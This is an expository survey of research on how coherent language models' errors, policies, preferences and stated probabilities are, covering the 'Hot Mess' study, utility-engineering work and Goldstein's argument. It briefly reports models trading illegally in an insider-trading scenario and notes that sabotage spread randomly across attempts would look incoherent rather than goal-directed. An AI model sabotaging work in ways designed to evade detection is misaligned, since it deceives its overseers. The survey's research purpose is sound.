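Voting over several answers helps only if a model doesn't make the same mistake every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) base their definition of incoherence in *The Hot Mess of AI* on the difference between mistakes that repeat and mistakes that vary. They give a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts. Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is how widely single answers scatter around that average.

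Error = Bias² + Variance

Error incoherence = Variance / Error

A score of 0 means that the model fails in the same way every time, which they liken to an AI pursuing the wrong goal. A score near 1 means that its failures follow no pattern. They call such a model a "hot mess". This measure compares separate attempts with a known right answer, whereas the previous section's measure compared an agent's choice with its later choices.

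Suppose two models answer ten yes-or-no questions many times each, and both are right 80% of the time. Model A always gets the same eight right and the same two wrong. Model B gets each question right on 80% of its attempts at that question. If a wrong answer counts as an error of 1, the averages are as follows.

| | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
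| Model B | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.8 |

The study uses this calculation for programming tasks, where each test of the code passes or fails. For multiple-choice questions, its main results use KL divergence instead. Bias is then the divergence of an average prediction from the correct answer, and variance is the average divergence of individual predictions from that average. Squared differences gave similar trends.

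On a pass-or-fail test, a model that passes with probability p has an error of 1 − p and a variance of p(1 − p), so its incoherence on that test equals its pass rate, p. A model that always fails the test scores 0, one that passes half the time scores 0.5, and one that fails once in a hundred attempts scores 0.99. Over many tests, the score is the probability that a second attempt would pass a test that the first attempt failed.

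### Longer reasoning

In summer 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 models. The tasks were GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), SWE-Bench (repairs to real software) and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. The models attempted each task 30 times. On GPQA and MMLU, these attempts used ten different sets of example questions, so the variance there includes the effect of changing the prompt.

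In every task and for every model, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty alone could explain this. To control for difficulty, the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, dividing them at the median. On GPQA, the longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but much more incoherent, and SWE-Bench showed a similar pattern for the number of actions. This doesn't establish that longer reasoning causes incoherence, since a model may also reason for longer because it has already become confused.

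A hard task can make a model repeat the same wrong answer instead of making random mistakes. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) had six models follow paths through images and report sequences of eight colours. When two runs both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence in 42% of cases for Kimi-K3, 47% for GPT-5.4 and 74% for GLM-4.6V. Such agreement would almost never happen by chance. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) repeatedly ran agents built on four models, for 8,000 runs in total. On the hardest questions, models behaved consistently in 61 cases, and 52 of these counted as wrong. The paper classifies about 70% of those 52 as genuine commitments to a wrong answer.

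### Larger models

The effect of model size depended on the experiment. Hägele and colleagues grouped questions by how long the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reasoned about them, to separate easy questions from hard ones. They compared smaller and larger models within each group, and repeated the analysis with the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families.

| Comparison | Errors of the larger model |
|---|---|
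| Qwen3 on easy MMLU questions | more coherent |
| Gemma 3 on four of the five MMLU groups | more coherent |
| Qwen3 and Gemma 3 on the hardest MMLU group | less coherent |
| Llama 3 on the hardest MMLU group | not less coherent |
| All three families on the hardest GPQA group | mostly less coherent |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on a survival-instinct questionnaire | less coherent |
| Small models trained to imitate an optimiser | less coherent |

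*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* points out that the rise in incoherence is slight for Gemma 3 and looks like noise for Qwen3. It concludes that in most of the experiments coherence stayed the same or improved with size. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the study's authors, replied that the overall result depends on how one weighs the experiments. His evidence that more intelligent systems are less coherent included a survey in which one group of people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another ranked them by coherence. The survey measures impressions of coherence rather than the variance of errors, so it cannot show how larger models' errors divide between bias and variance.

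The opposite trends on easy and hard questions may simply reflect larger models being more accurate. Suppose a small model passes each of ten hard tests 10% of the time and a large one passes each 50% of the time. Incoherence, the share of error due to variance, rises from 0.1 to 0.5. On ten easy tests, suppose the small model passes nine of them 80% of the time each and the large one passes the same nine 99% of the time each, while the tenth is faulty and neither model ever passes it. Incoherence falls from 0.51 to 0.08, because the faulty test now accounts for nearly all the errors. Incoherence is therefore not comparable between models with different error rates unless bias and variance are also reported separately.

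### Imitating an optimiser

The study's most controlled experiment had a known goal, which was to reach the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of four variables. Hägele and colleagues recorded 20,000 runs of a simple optimiser, each taking 4,096 steps towards that point. They trained transformers with between 47 thousand and 5 million parameters to predict the next step from the current position, then had each model choose 2,048 steps by itself. In MDP terms, the position is the state and the step is the action.

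Incoherence rose with the number of steps. Larger models had less bias and less variance, but bias fell faster than variance as models grew, so the larger models' remaining errors were more incoherent. The researchers conclude that models learn the right target sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably.

The small models complicate this conclusion. After some time they could no longer follow the correct path and stalled, which reduced their variance. This makes them look coherent, although they are stuck rather than heading for a different target. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* draws a general distinction between bias due to lack of ability and bias due to a tendency to pursue something else. The models also decoded greedily and would repeat the same path from the same start, so the variance here is between 4,096 starting points rather than between repeated attempts.

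### Reasoning budgets and averaging

Developers can set a reasoning budget for some models. Raising it improved results on GPQA and slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. This reduction was much smaller than the difference in incoherence between short and long attempts under the same budget. Hägele and colleagues suspect that larger budgets help models detect and correct errors, but the companies that make the models don't publish enough detail to check this.

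Averaging several attempts had a more predictable effect. The researchers used 320 answers per question from o4-mini and averaged the predictions in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size while bias stayed the same, as theory predicts. For Model B, averaging four attempts would reduce the variance from 0.16 to 0.04 and the incoherence from 0.8 to 0.5. Averaging sixteen would reduce the incoherence to 0.2. An agent that sends emails or deletes files usually can't average repeated attempts, because it can't return to the starting state.

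### Whether the variance share says anything about goals

The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* originally called the measure "incoherence". After readers objected, the researchers adopted the narrower term "error incoherence" in their summary. One of them suggested that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise, and acknowledged that the study did not examine other kinds of coherence, such as whether the errors within one transcript fit together.

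The main objections still apply under the new name. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* describes a hypothetical model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its incoherence is almost 1, yet it hardly ever errs and could pursue a goal very effectively. By the same measure, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent. Sohl-Dickstein accepted the second example. He thought the first model would still be better to have, because any unintended goal it pursued would differ from one attempt to the next.

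That reply assumes that unintended goals show up as repeated errors. One commenter expected this because a capable system with the wrong goal can identify the action that best serves that goal and has no reason to choose at random. The same commenter considered the study extremely weak evidence about much more capable AI. Another pointed out that good players randomise in many games, so skilful play can have high variance. Sabotage can too, since an agent that deliberately spoils one attempt in ten, at random so that nobody notices a pattern, has an incoherence of 0.9.

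Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs well-defined targets, such as correct answers or tests of code, so it is of little use for studying open-ended goals or hidden objectives. They still take their results as evidence that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the coherent pursuit of goals nobody trained for. The results support the narrower claim that the 2025 models they tested failed less predictably when the models reasoned or acted for longer. The results do not show whether those models had stable goals, because a model with a stable goal can still fail unpredictably when it tries to achieve it.

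### Repetition in agents' actions

Other researchers measure how much repeated attempts vary without comparing them to a right answer. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of consistency: whether the attempts have the same outcome, whether they follow similar paths, and whether they use similar amounts of resources. An agent can be consistent in one way and not in another. For example, it might always book the right flight but search for it differently each time.

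*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) ran six models repeatedly on 19 tasks and recorded which tools they used, in what order and with what inputs. The models differed significantly in how consistently they ordered their tools, but the choice of model explained only about 15% of the variation. They did not differ significantly in how consistent their inputs were. Input consistency depended more on how clear the task was, and ambiguous requests reduced it by 28%. About 60% of the divergence between runs began in the first two steps.

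*Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that an agent could behave consistently when it retried a task and still have no strategy that carried over to other tasks. Frontier models stayed consistent on both easy and hard tasks, while Llama models varied more. The paper warns that an agent that fails in the same way on every task is perfectly consistent, so the paper's measure of consistency needs to be paired with a measure of competence.

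### Four conditions for a coherent policy

A model can respond identically every time it gets the same prompt and still behave differently when someone rewords that prompt. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, test for this. They call a policy coherent if its verdicts stay the same when nothing relevant to the decision changes, but can change when something relevant does. They don't say which verdict is right in a dilemma.

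Each of their scenarios ends with the agent choosing whether to take an action. The researchers write each scenario in five wordings and at five levels of escalation, with one quantity, such as the amount of harm, increasing from each level to the next. Let p̄ⱼ be the share of attempts at level j in which the agent takes the action, averaged over the five wordings. The four conditions are as follows.

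- Verdict stability: wording should make no difference. S = 1 − √(average of σⱼ² / 0.30), where σⱼ² is the variance between wordings at level j after subtracting sampling noise, and 0.30 is the largest variance that five wordings can have.
- Monotonicity: as the stakes rise, the verdict may change but should not swing back and forth. M = |p̄₅ − p̄₁| / Σ |p̄ⱼ₊₁ − p̄ⱼ|, with a correction for noise.
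- Decisiveness: the agent should not behave like a tossed coin. D = 1 − 4 × average of p̄ⱼ(1 − p̄ⱼ).
- Pareto viability: when everyone affected prefers one option and those in authority permit it, the agent should choose it. P = 2c − 1, where c is the share of such cases in which it does.

For example, an agent that acts in 20%, 40%, 60%, 50% and 80% of attempts at the five levels has a net change of 0.6 and a total movement of 0.8, so M is 0.75 before the correction. The overall score is the geometric mean

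C = (S × M × D × max(0, P))^¼

If any condition scores zero, so does the whole.

In the first of three scenarios, an agent monitoring a chemical plant detects a leak and must decide whether to intervene before a legal review. In the second, a support agent can recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. In the third, a financial company's agent can answer a question about data policy directly or only link to the policy. Each model attempted every combination of wording and level 100 times in the ambiguous version of each scenario, and 20 times in each of two other versions that made one option clearly right. That makes 10,500 attempts per model, all at a temperature of 0.7.

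### Results for nine models

| Model | Chemical leak | Data policy | Customer's plan | Average C | Largest spread between wordings (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 88 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 99 |
| Llama 3.3 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 73 |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 46 |
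| GLM 5.1 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 75 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 97 |

The last column gives the largest of each model's 15 spreads. At one level of one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never took the action under one wording and almost always took it under another. These maximums are not typical, but eight of the nine models had at least one spread above 50 percentage points.

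The models seldom swung back and forth as the stakes rose, and only 5 of the 27 combinations of model and scenario had a monotonicity below 0.9. Low decisiveness was more common. In the data-policy scenario, six models scored below 0.2 because they chose each option about half the time. It is debatable whether this is a fault, since both options are defensible and an agent that finds them equally good may choose at random without making a mistake.

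Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 did best in that scenario with opposite policies. Sonnet nearly always disclosed the information, while Kimi followed the company's preference for a link in 85 to 90% of attempts. A high score therefore does not depend on holding a particular moral view. But Sonnet's firmness lowered its Pareto viability, which was only 0.43. It kept disclosing even after the legal team said the internal documents contained errors and the customer asked to read the policy online. GPT-5.4 had a perfect 1.0 on Pareto viability despite scoring low on the other three conditions.

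These scores do not rank the models consistently. The rank correlation between the chemical-leak and data-policy scores is about −0.6, so models that did well in one scenario tended to do badly in the other, though with nine models this could be chance. The average score also does not simply follow capability, since the older Llama 3.3 scored higher than GPT-5.4. Libert and colleagues say they meant to demonstrate a method, not to rank models. They also note that holding one firm preference is the easiest way to score well, so training for a high score might produce rigid rule-following.

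A separate test used a published scenario about insider trading and changed one kind of detail at a time. Llama 3.3's rate of illegal trading ranged from 0% with certain company names to 88.7% under other variants. Across the four models that sometimes traded illegally, changing the names of people or tools had weak to moderate effects, and rewording the messages had a strong effect. Temperature also mattered, as DeepSeek V3.1 traded illegally in 5.3% of attempts at temperature 0 and 53.3% at 0.6. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B never traded illegally under any variant. They may have had a firm policy, or they may have recognised the scenario from their training.

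Libert and colleagues offer two explanations for the instability, and their data fit both. A model may have an underlying policy that irrelevant details obscure, in which case training could make it more stable. Or the model may have no such policy and only be responding to the wording.

### One policy across equivalent states

In the token-level MDP, two wordings of a dilemma are different states, and a model that treats them differently breaks no rule. Verdict stability requires a map φ from texts to situations and then asks whether

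π(a | x) = π(a | x′) whenever φ(x) = φ(x′)

If this equation fails, the model has no single policy defined on situations, so it makes little sense to ask which goal that policy serves. Even if it holds, the policy may not be optimal for any interesting goal. As with final-outcome coherence, the researchers must choose the map, here by deciding which details are irrelevant. Error incoherence instead measures how much the result varies between attempts from the same or nearly the same state. For example, a policy that always tosses a fair coin satisfies the equation perfectly but still produces varied results.

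To try both approaches on the four agents, suppose the robot starts in the Hall with two turns and a working door. The action is finishing in the Lab, and the owner's instructions come in five wordings. In the clear-cut cases, the owner orders the robot to finish in the Lab half the time and to stay out of it the other half. Error incoherence counts finishing anywhere but the Lab as an error, except in the last row, where the target is whatever the owner ordered. Monotonicity is 1 throughout.

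| Agent | Error incoherence | Stability | Decisiveness | Pareto viability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: always stays or always moves | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Random | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Single-goal, with a slip in 1% of attempts | 0.99 | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Context-dependent, lamp on for two of the five wordings | 0.4 | about 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Context-dependent, lamp on only when the owner orders the Lab | undefined (no errors) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

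Error incoherence is highest for the robot that almost always reaches its goal and zero for the constant robot, which never reaches the Lab. These two robots get almost the same results on the four conditions, since both ignore orders and do the same thing whatever the wording. Only the context-dependent robot can pass all four, and only if the lamp carries information the observer considers relevant.

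## Consistency of preferences and beliefs across separate questions

Libert and colleagues reworded a decision without changing its options. Other researchers keep the wording and change the options, asking a model to choose between A and B, B and C, and A and C in separate conversations. They then check whether the choices are consistent.

Each question is a one-step decision in which the question is the starting state, the answer is the action, and the chosen option is the final state, so the test for final-outcome coherence applies directly. Comparing A, B and C in pairs takes three questions with two possible answers each, which allows eight patterns of answers. Six match a ranking of the options and pass. The other two are cycles, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, and they fail because they fit only if all three options have equal value. The test can rule out these cycles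 only because the same options recur across questions. If choosing B over A and choosing B over C led to different final states, all eight patterns would pass.

The test gets stricter as the number of options grows. Random answers fit some ranking 75% of the time with three options, 12% with five and 0.24% with seven. These tests cannot detect bad planning, because no answer affects the questions that follow.

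### Transitivity, the expected-utility axioms and GARP

In symbols, with ≽ for "is at least as good as" and L, M and N for lotteries, von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms are:

- completeness: x ≽ y or y ≽ x, for every pair;
- transitivity: if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z;
- continuity: if L is better than M and M is better than N, some mixture pL + (1−p)N is exactly as good as M;
- independence: L ≽ M exactly when pL + (1−p)N ≽ pM + (1−p)N, for every p above 0.

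For a finite set of options, the first two axioms guarantee that each option x can be assigned a number u(x) so that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y. Only the order of these numbers matters. An agent can violate independence with just two choices. Suppose it prefers a certain $50 to a 50% chance of $120, but prefers a 5% chance of $120 to a 10% chance of $50. Each option in the second pair is a 10% chance of the matching option in the first, so independence requires the agent to rank both pairs the same way.

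*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) evaluates language models on all four axioms. According to Andrews, violations were widespread, but models complied much better when they used more tokens for reasoning. Andrews also notes that conditions such as continuity have no content for a finite set of options, so he recommends tests designed for finite data.

The best known of these is the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP), which applies to spending. A shopper who buys bundle x when bundle y costs no more reveals a preference for x over y, and such preferences can form chains. GARP requires that if a chain leads from x to y, x was not cheaper than y when the shopper bought y.

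For example, a shopper has $10 a day. On Monday apples cost $1 and loaves $2, and the shopper buys 2 apples and 4 loaves. On Tuesday the prices are reversed, and the shopper buys 4 apples and 2 loaves. On each day the other day's bundle would have cost only $8, so the shopper reveals a preference for each bundle over the other, which violates GARP. The critical cost efficiency index measures the size of the violation. If we count a preference only when the rejected bundle cost less than a fraction e of the budget, the contradiction disappears once e falls to 0.8, so the index is 0.8. A perfect score is 1.

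By Afriat's theorem, purchases satisfy GARP if and only if they maximise some utility function that rises with the quantity of goods, which excludes the constant function. Andrews ran no experiments himself but reports that GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 on this index in a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues, higher than people in comparable experiments. The tasks had only two goods and few budgets, which makes violations rarer. In another study he cites, giving models a role such as "economist" substantially reduced their compliance.

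### Utility Engineering

The most influential evidence that preferences become more coherent as models become more capable comes from *Utility Engineering* by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" or "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They asked 18 open and 5 proprietary models to choose the outcome they preferred from a pair, answering only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers into a probability of choosing each outcome.

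To these probabilities they fitted a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of each outcome x varies around a mean μ(x) with variance σ²(x):

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a parrot has a mean utility of 1, a kayak has a mean of 0 and both have a variance of ½, the formula predicts that the model will choose the parrot 84% of the time. The better the formula predicts choices that weren't used to fit it, the more coherent the preferences are.

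Mazeika and colleagues compared the results with each model's size or its score on MMLU.

| Measure | Result for larger or more capable models |
|---|---|
| Confidence in choices between two outcomes | higher |
| Circles among three outcomes | rarer, below 1% for the largest models |
| Accuracy of the fitted utilities on new pairs | higher |
| Gap between a lottery's utility and the average utility of its outcomes | smaller |
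| Open-ended answers that name the option with the highest utility | more common, above 60% for the largest models |

Another experiment in the paper comes closer to sequential choice. It used 20 small processes in which two starting situations lead to a good or a bad ending with different probabilities. If the good ending is worth 10 and the bad one 0, a start with a 70% chance of the good ending should be worth 7, and one with a 20% chance should be worth 2. This is the Bellman equation for a process without choices. Larger models' utilities fitted it better. The fit stayed poor when the experiment used unrealistic probabilities instead, which is evidence that the result does not come just from a flexible fitting method.

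The drop in circular preferences is harder to interpret because it may partly reflect firmer answers. When a model chooses each option half the time, independently sampled answers form a circle in one triple out of four, even though indifference is transitive. A small model that always answers "A" also looks indifferent once the researchers combine its answers from both orders of the options. Some of the drop could therefore come from larger models being less influenced by that order.

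### Preferences over graded statements

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether such preferences extend to new cases. They started from 146 of the same statements and identified, for each, one property that makes the outcome more or less desirable. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each statement, and people reviewed the results. A set about free speech, for instance, might run from permission to criticise officials in private to full protection for public criticism. GPT-5.5 checked the order of the versions, and 100 sets passed.

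Each model compared all seven versions with 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair. If a model's values are coherent, a stronger version should win at least as often as a weaker one against the same statement. Ordered from the weakest version to the strongest, win rates of 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.90 pass, but the series would fail if the fifth rate were 0.48, because that is lower than the fourth. Each model produced 3,000 series, and the table gives the percentage that passed.

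| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| GLM-4.5 hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 |
| Mistral Small | – | 59.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0 | – |
| Ministral-3B | 58.2 | – |
| GLM-4.5 base | 10.1 | – |

Coherence did not rise steadily with model size. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and the small Llama model scored slightly higher than the full GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training small models on the outputs of larger ones may itself make the small models more coherent, and they acknowledge that this makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

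Reasoning added 17 to 33 points in the GPT-5.4 family but only 2 to 4 for Nemotron and Opus, and GLM-4.5 did worse with it. Part of the gain may be an artefact, because a flat series passes, even if it is flat because the model always rejects the graded statement. When the GPT-5.4 models reasoned, the share of series with a statistically significant trend fell by 9 to 12 points, so some series may have passed because they had become flat.

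When the models compared two versions of the same statement directly, they chose the stronger one 91 to 99% of the time, so the failures are not due to disagreement about which version is better. The GLM base model did not take this test. The failures were concentrated in certain subjects. With reasoning on, the pass rate averaged 89% for statements about life and species, but 39% for personal freedom and 43% for religion. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text.

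### Why the two studies can disagree

The tests disagree partly because the graded test is stricter. A fall in the win rate from 0.90 to 0.85 fails the graded test but doesn't make the preferences circular, because the model still usually prefers both versions to the comparison statement. A series also fails if any one of its six steps fails. If each step failed independently 8% of the time, about 60% of series would pass, which is close to the average for all the configurations tested.

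The options also differ, since many pairs in *Utility Engineering* are as far apart in value as a kayak and an asteroid impact, while neighbouring versions of one statement are so close that a small irrelevant influence can reverse their order. Despite the failures, a version's position in its set predicted new choices well for nearly every set. A utility function can therefore describe a model's choices quite accurately and still miss many small reversals.

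Averaging over the order of the options can also turn circular preferences into a consistent ranking. Suppose that when a model sees the options in one order, it prefers A to B and B to C with probability 0.9, and C to A with probability 0.6. In the other order, it prefers B to A and C to B with probability 0.6, and A to C with probability 0.9. Both sets of preferences are circular. But after averaging, the model prefers A to B, B to C and A to C with probability 0.65 each, which ranks A first, B second and C third.

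*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) found this effect in real models by asking five of them which of two moral violations was worse, for example physical harm or disloyalty. The violations covered seven moral principles at six levels of severity, and each pair appeared in both orders, so each model produced 12 sets of choices, one for each severity level and order. In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's majority choices fitted a single ranking of the principles, compared with the 0.24% of sets expected from random answers. Only 8 sets fitted a ranking with a choice probability of at least 0.9 on every pair, and 6 of these came from GPT-5.2. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the pattern of inconsistencies, in 26 of 30 cases.

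When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, and the four rankings were nearly identical. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the model's individual sets. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over only two orders of the same question, so averaging may have had a smaller effect in their study, but their evidence is still mainly about average preferences.

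### Stated probabilities and decisions

Beliefs can also be inconsistent across questions. De Finetti proved that a finite set of stated probabilities fits some probability distribution if and only if nobody can construct a Dutch book from it. A Dutch book is a combination of bets that loses money whatever happens. Andrews proposes to score a model by the largest guaranteed loss per dollar staked, which a computer can calculate from the model's answers without knowing which events occurred.

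*OptimismBench* (2026) includes two simpler checks. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never rated "A and B" as more likely than A alone, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 5% of cases and Mistral Large in 10%. In the other check, the stated probability should have moved in one direction as some quantity increased, but it moved the wrong way in 28 to 33% of cases. Haiku (29.3%) and the much more capable Opus (29.2%) had almost the same error rate. The choice of check can therefore affect whether consistency separates strong models from weak ones.

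A model could have consistent probabilities and still not act on them. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, gave models descriptions of patients and asked for the probability of a condition. In a separate conversation, the model had to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability is the belief behind the decision, then once we know that probability, knowing whether the patient has the condition should not help us predict the model's choice. Suppose a model reports a 30% risk of heart disease for every patient in a group but diagnoses it mostly in those who really have it. The model must have used information that its stated probability didn't reflect.

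The researchers tested four model configurations on four medical tasks, using 200 cases per task and five repetitions. All 16 combinations failed a statistical test of this condition. The table shows the percentage by which the error in predicting a model's decision fell when the researchers used the patient's true condition as well as the stated probability, rather than the stated probability alone.

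| Model | Heart disease | Crying infants | Fever in children | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 16.4 | 14.8 | 12.7 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.2 | 11.5 | 4.7 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 22.8 | −2.4 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 3.0 | 0.6 | 8.4 | 12.3 |

More reasoning brought GPT-5's stated probabilities closer to its decisions on every task, but no model was best on all of them. A model might also treat some patients differently for reasons unrelated to the probability of illness. When the researchers allowed for this by including the symptoms in the prediction, 12 of the 16 combinations still showed a significant improvement, though the improvement for DeepSeek on diabetes was only 0.01%.

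Yamin and colleagues also checked whether models became more likely to give a positive diagnosis, relative to a negative one, as their stated probability rose. They did in 15 of the 16 combinations, without significant exceptions. Yamin and colleagues conclude that stated probabilities are often a useful but imperfect guide to decisions. Models that did well on these tests were not consistently better at giving probabilities that add up, so the two kinds of consistency need separate tests.

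A stricter test would check whether one set of beliefs and one utility function explain all of a model's choices. Suppose a model buys claims that pay $1 if it rains and claims that pay $1 if it stays dry. With $24 to spend, it buys 30 rain claims at 60 cents and 20 dry claims at 30 cents. With $240 and the prices reversed, it buys 200 rain claims and 300 dry claims. These purchases satisfy GARP because the model couldn't have afforded the second bundle the first time. But if an agent values each extra dollar no more than the last, buying more of the more expensive claim makes sense only if its event is at least twice as likely as the other. For such an agent, the first purchase requires rain to be at least twice as likely as dry weather and the second requires the reverse, so no single set of beliefs explains both. Echenique and Saito published a complete test of this kind in 2015, and Andrews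 found no study that had applied it to language models.

### Goldstein's argument that language models must be incoherent

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues from three premises that no amount of training will remove these failures.

1. An ideally rational model's probabilities for different answers reflect a consistent view of what the words mean. The probability of "yes" to "Is A true?", for example, equals the probability of "no" to "Is A not true?".
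2. The software selects an answer by its probability, taking the most likely one or sampling. It does not calculate which answer has the highest expected value.
3. The model is uncertain. It divides its probability among several views of the world, none of which has more than half.

Suppose A and B cannot both be true, and a model divides its probability among three views.

| View | Probability of the view | A | B | A or B |
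|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Most likely answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

Each view is coherent, and so is the weighted average. The most likely answers are incoherent because views 2 and 3 give the same answer only for "A or B", where their combined weight exceeds that of view 1. If the model treats these most likely answers as prices for $100 bets, it will buy a bet on A for $30 and a bet on B for $40, and sell a bet on "A or B" for $30. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so the model loses $40. On Andrews's measure, this is a guaranteed loss of 13 cents per dollar staked.

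The same thing happens with preferences. Suppose a model gives probability 0.4 to the ranking A > B > C and 0.2 each to B > C > A, C > A > B and C > B > A. It then prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 0.6. If it always gives the most likely answer, its preferences form a cycle. Sampling each answer produces cycles more easily, since two different rankings can be enough.

Goldstein accepts that the argument applies only to separate conversations. A model that has its earlier answers in context can make later ones consistent with them. Reasoning may weaken the argument further. A model could write down the three views, calculate the average of 21% and then give that answer with near certainty, although it might reason differently in another conversation.

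A more basic objection is that the third premise doesn't follow from the architecture. A next-word predictor could always name the option that comes first alphabetically, and its choices would never be circular. Goldstein replies that training rewards accurate prediction of varied text and penalises extreme probabilities. This reasonably describes training on text, but later training rewards particular answers and can make a model almost certain of them. In half of its sets of moral choices, GPT-5.2 was at least 90% certain on every pair.

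The results on moral choices also cast doubt on whether the first premise describes current models. Only 13 of the 60 sets fitted a mixture of rankings like the one in Goldstein's example. This does not refute Goldstein, because the premise describes an ideal model and a model without circles among seven principles may have them elsewhere. But it does mean we cannot use the argument to estimate how often real models contradict themselves. If the argument is sound, every language model fails strict coherence across conversations, and we could distinguish models only by how often circles occur or by the size of the guaranteed loss.

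### What a fixed ranking would score

Perfect consistency requires no understanding of the options. The model that chooses by alphabetical order has firm preferences without cycles, and a utility function fits them exactly. A shopper who spends the whole budget on the first item in the list scores 1 on the efficiency index. Someone who is certain of one detailed story about tomorrow, and so gives every event a probability of 0 or 1, is safe from Dutch books. For this reason, Andrews recommends his tests only alongside other evaluations.

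The graded-statement test is harder to pass with an arbitrary rule if the researcher uses both parts. A model that always rejects the graded statement passes every series, but it must also identify the stronger of two versions when it compares them directly. This added requirement depends on the judgment of the people and models that ordered the versions.

A language model could also have learned the ranking that most people would give. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities become more alike as capability rises, which they attribute to overlapping training data. If more capable models know common opinion better, their answers would become more consistent for that reason, even if the ranking had no influence on what they do as agents. Choosing the highest-utility option in open-ended answers is some evidence of influence, but those answers are still statements about preferences.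 The tests described earlier found a consistent gap between models' measured preferences and their actions.

The four test robots show how much the results depend on how the questions are asked. For each of the three pairs of rooms, each robot says which room it would rather finish in. The single-goal robot prefers the Lab, then the Hall, then the Dock, since the Hall is nearer to the Lab than the Dock is. The lamp is on for a random half of the questions. When it is off, the context-dependent robot prefers the Dock, then the Lab, then the Hall.

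| Agent | Chance that the three answers form a circle | Average probability of the more common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Constant: names the first room, alphabetical order | 0 | 1 |
| Constant: names the first room, random order | 25% | 0.5 |
| Random | 25% | 0.5 |
| Single-goal | 0 | 1 |
| Context-dependent, lamp left out | 25% | 0.67 |
| Context-dependent, lamp included | 0 | 1 |

The constant robot looks as coherent as the single-goal robot when the order of options is fixed, but the same as the random robot when the order is random. The context-dependent robot's choices form circles as often as the random robot's when the observer ignores the lamp, though it never contradicts itself under either lamp setting.

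The diagnostic test cannot separate the constant and random agents either. Yamin and colleagues point out that an agent that makes choices and reports probabilities at random passes it, because the patient's condition never helps predict its choices. An agent that gives every patient the same diagnosis passes for the same reason.
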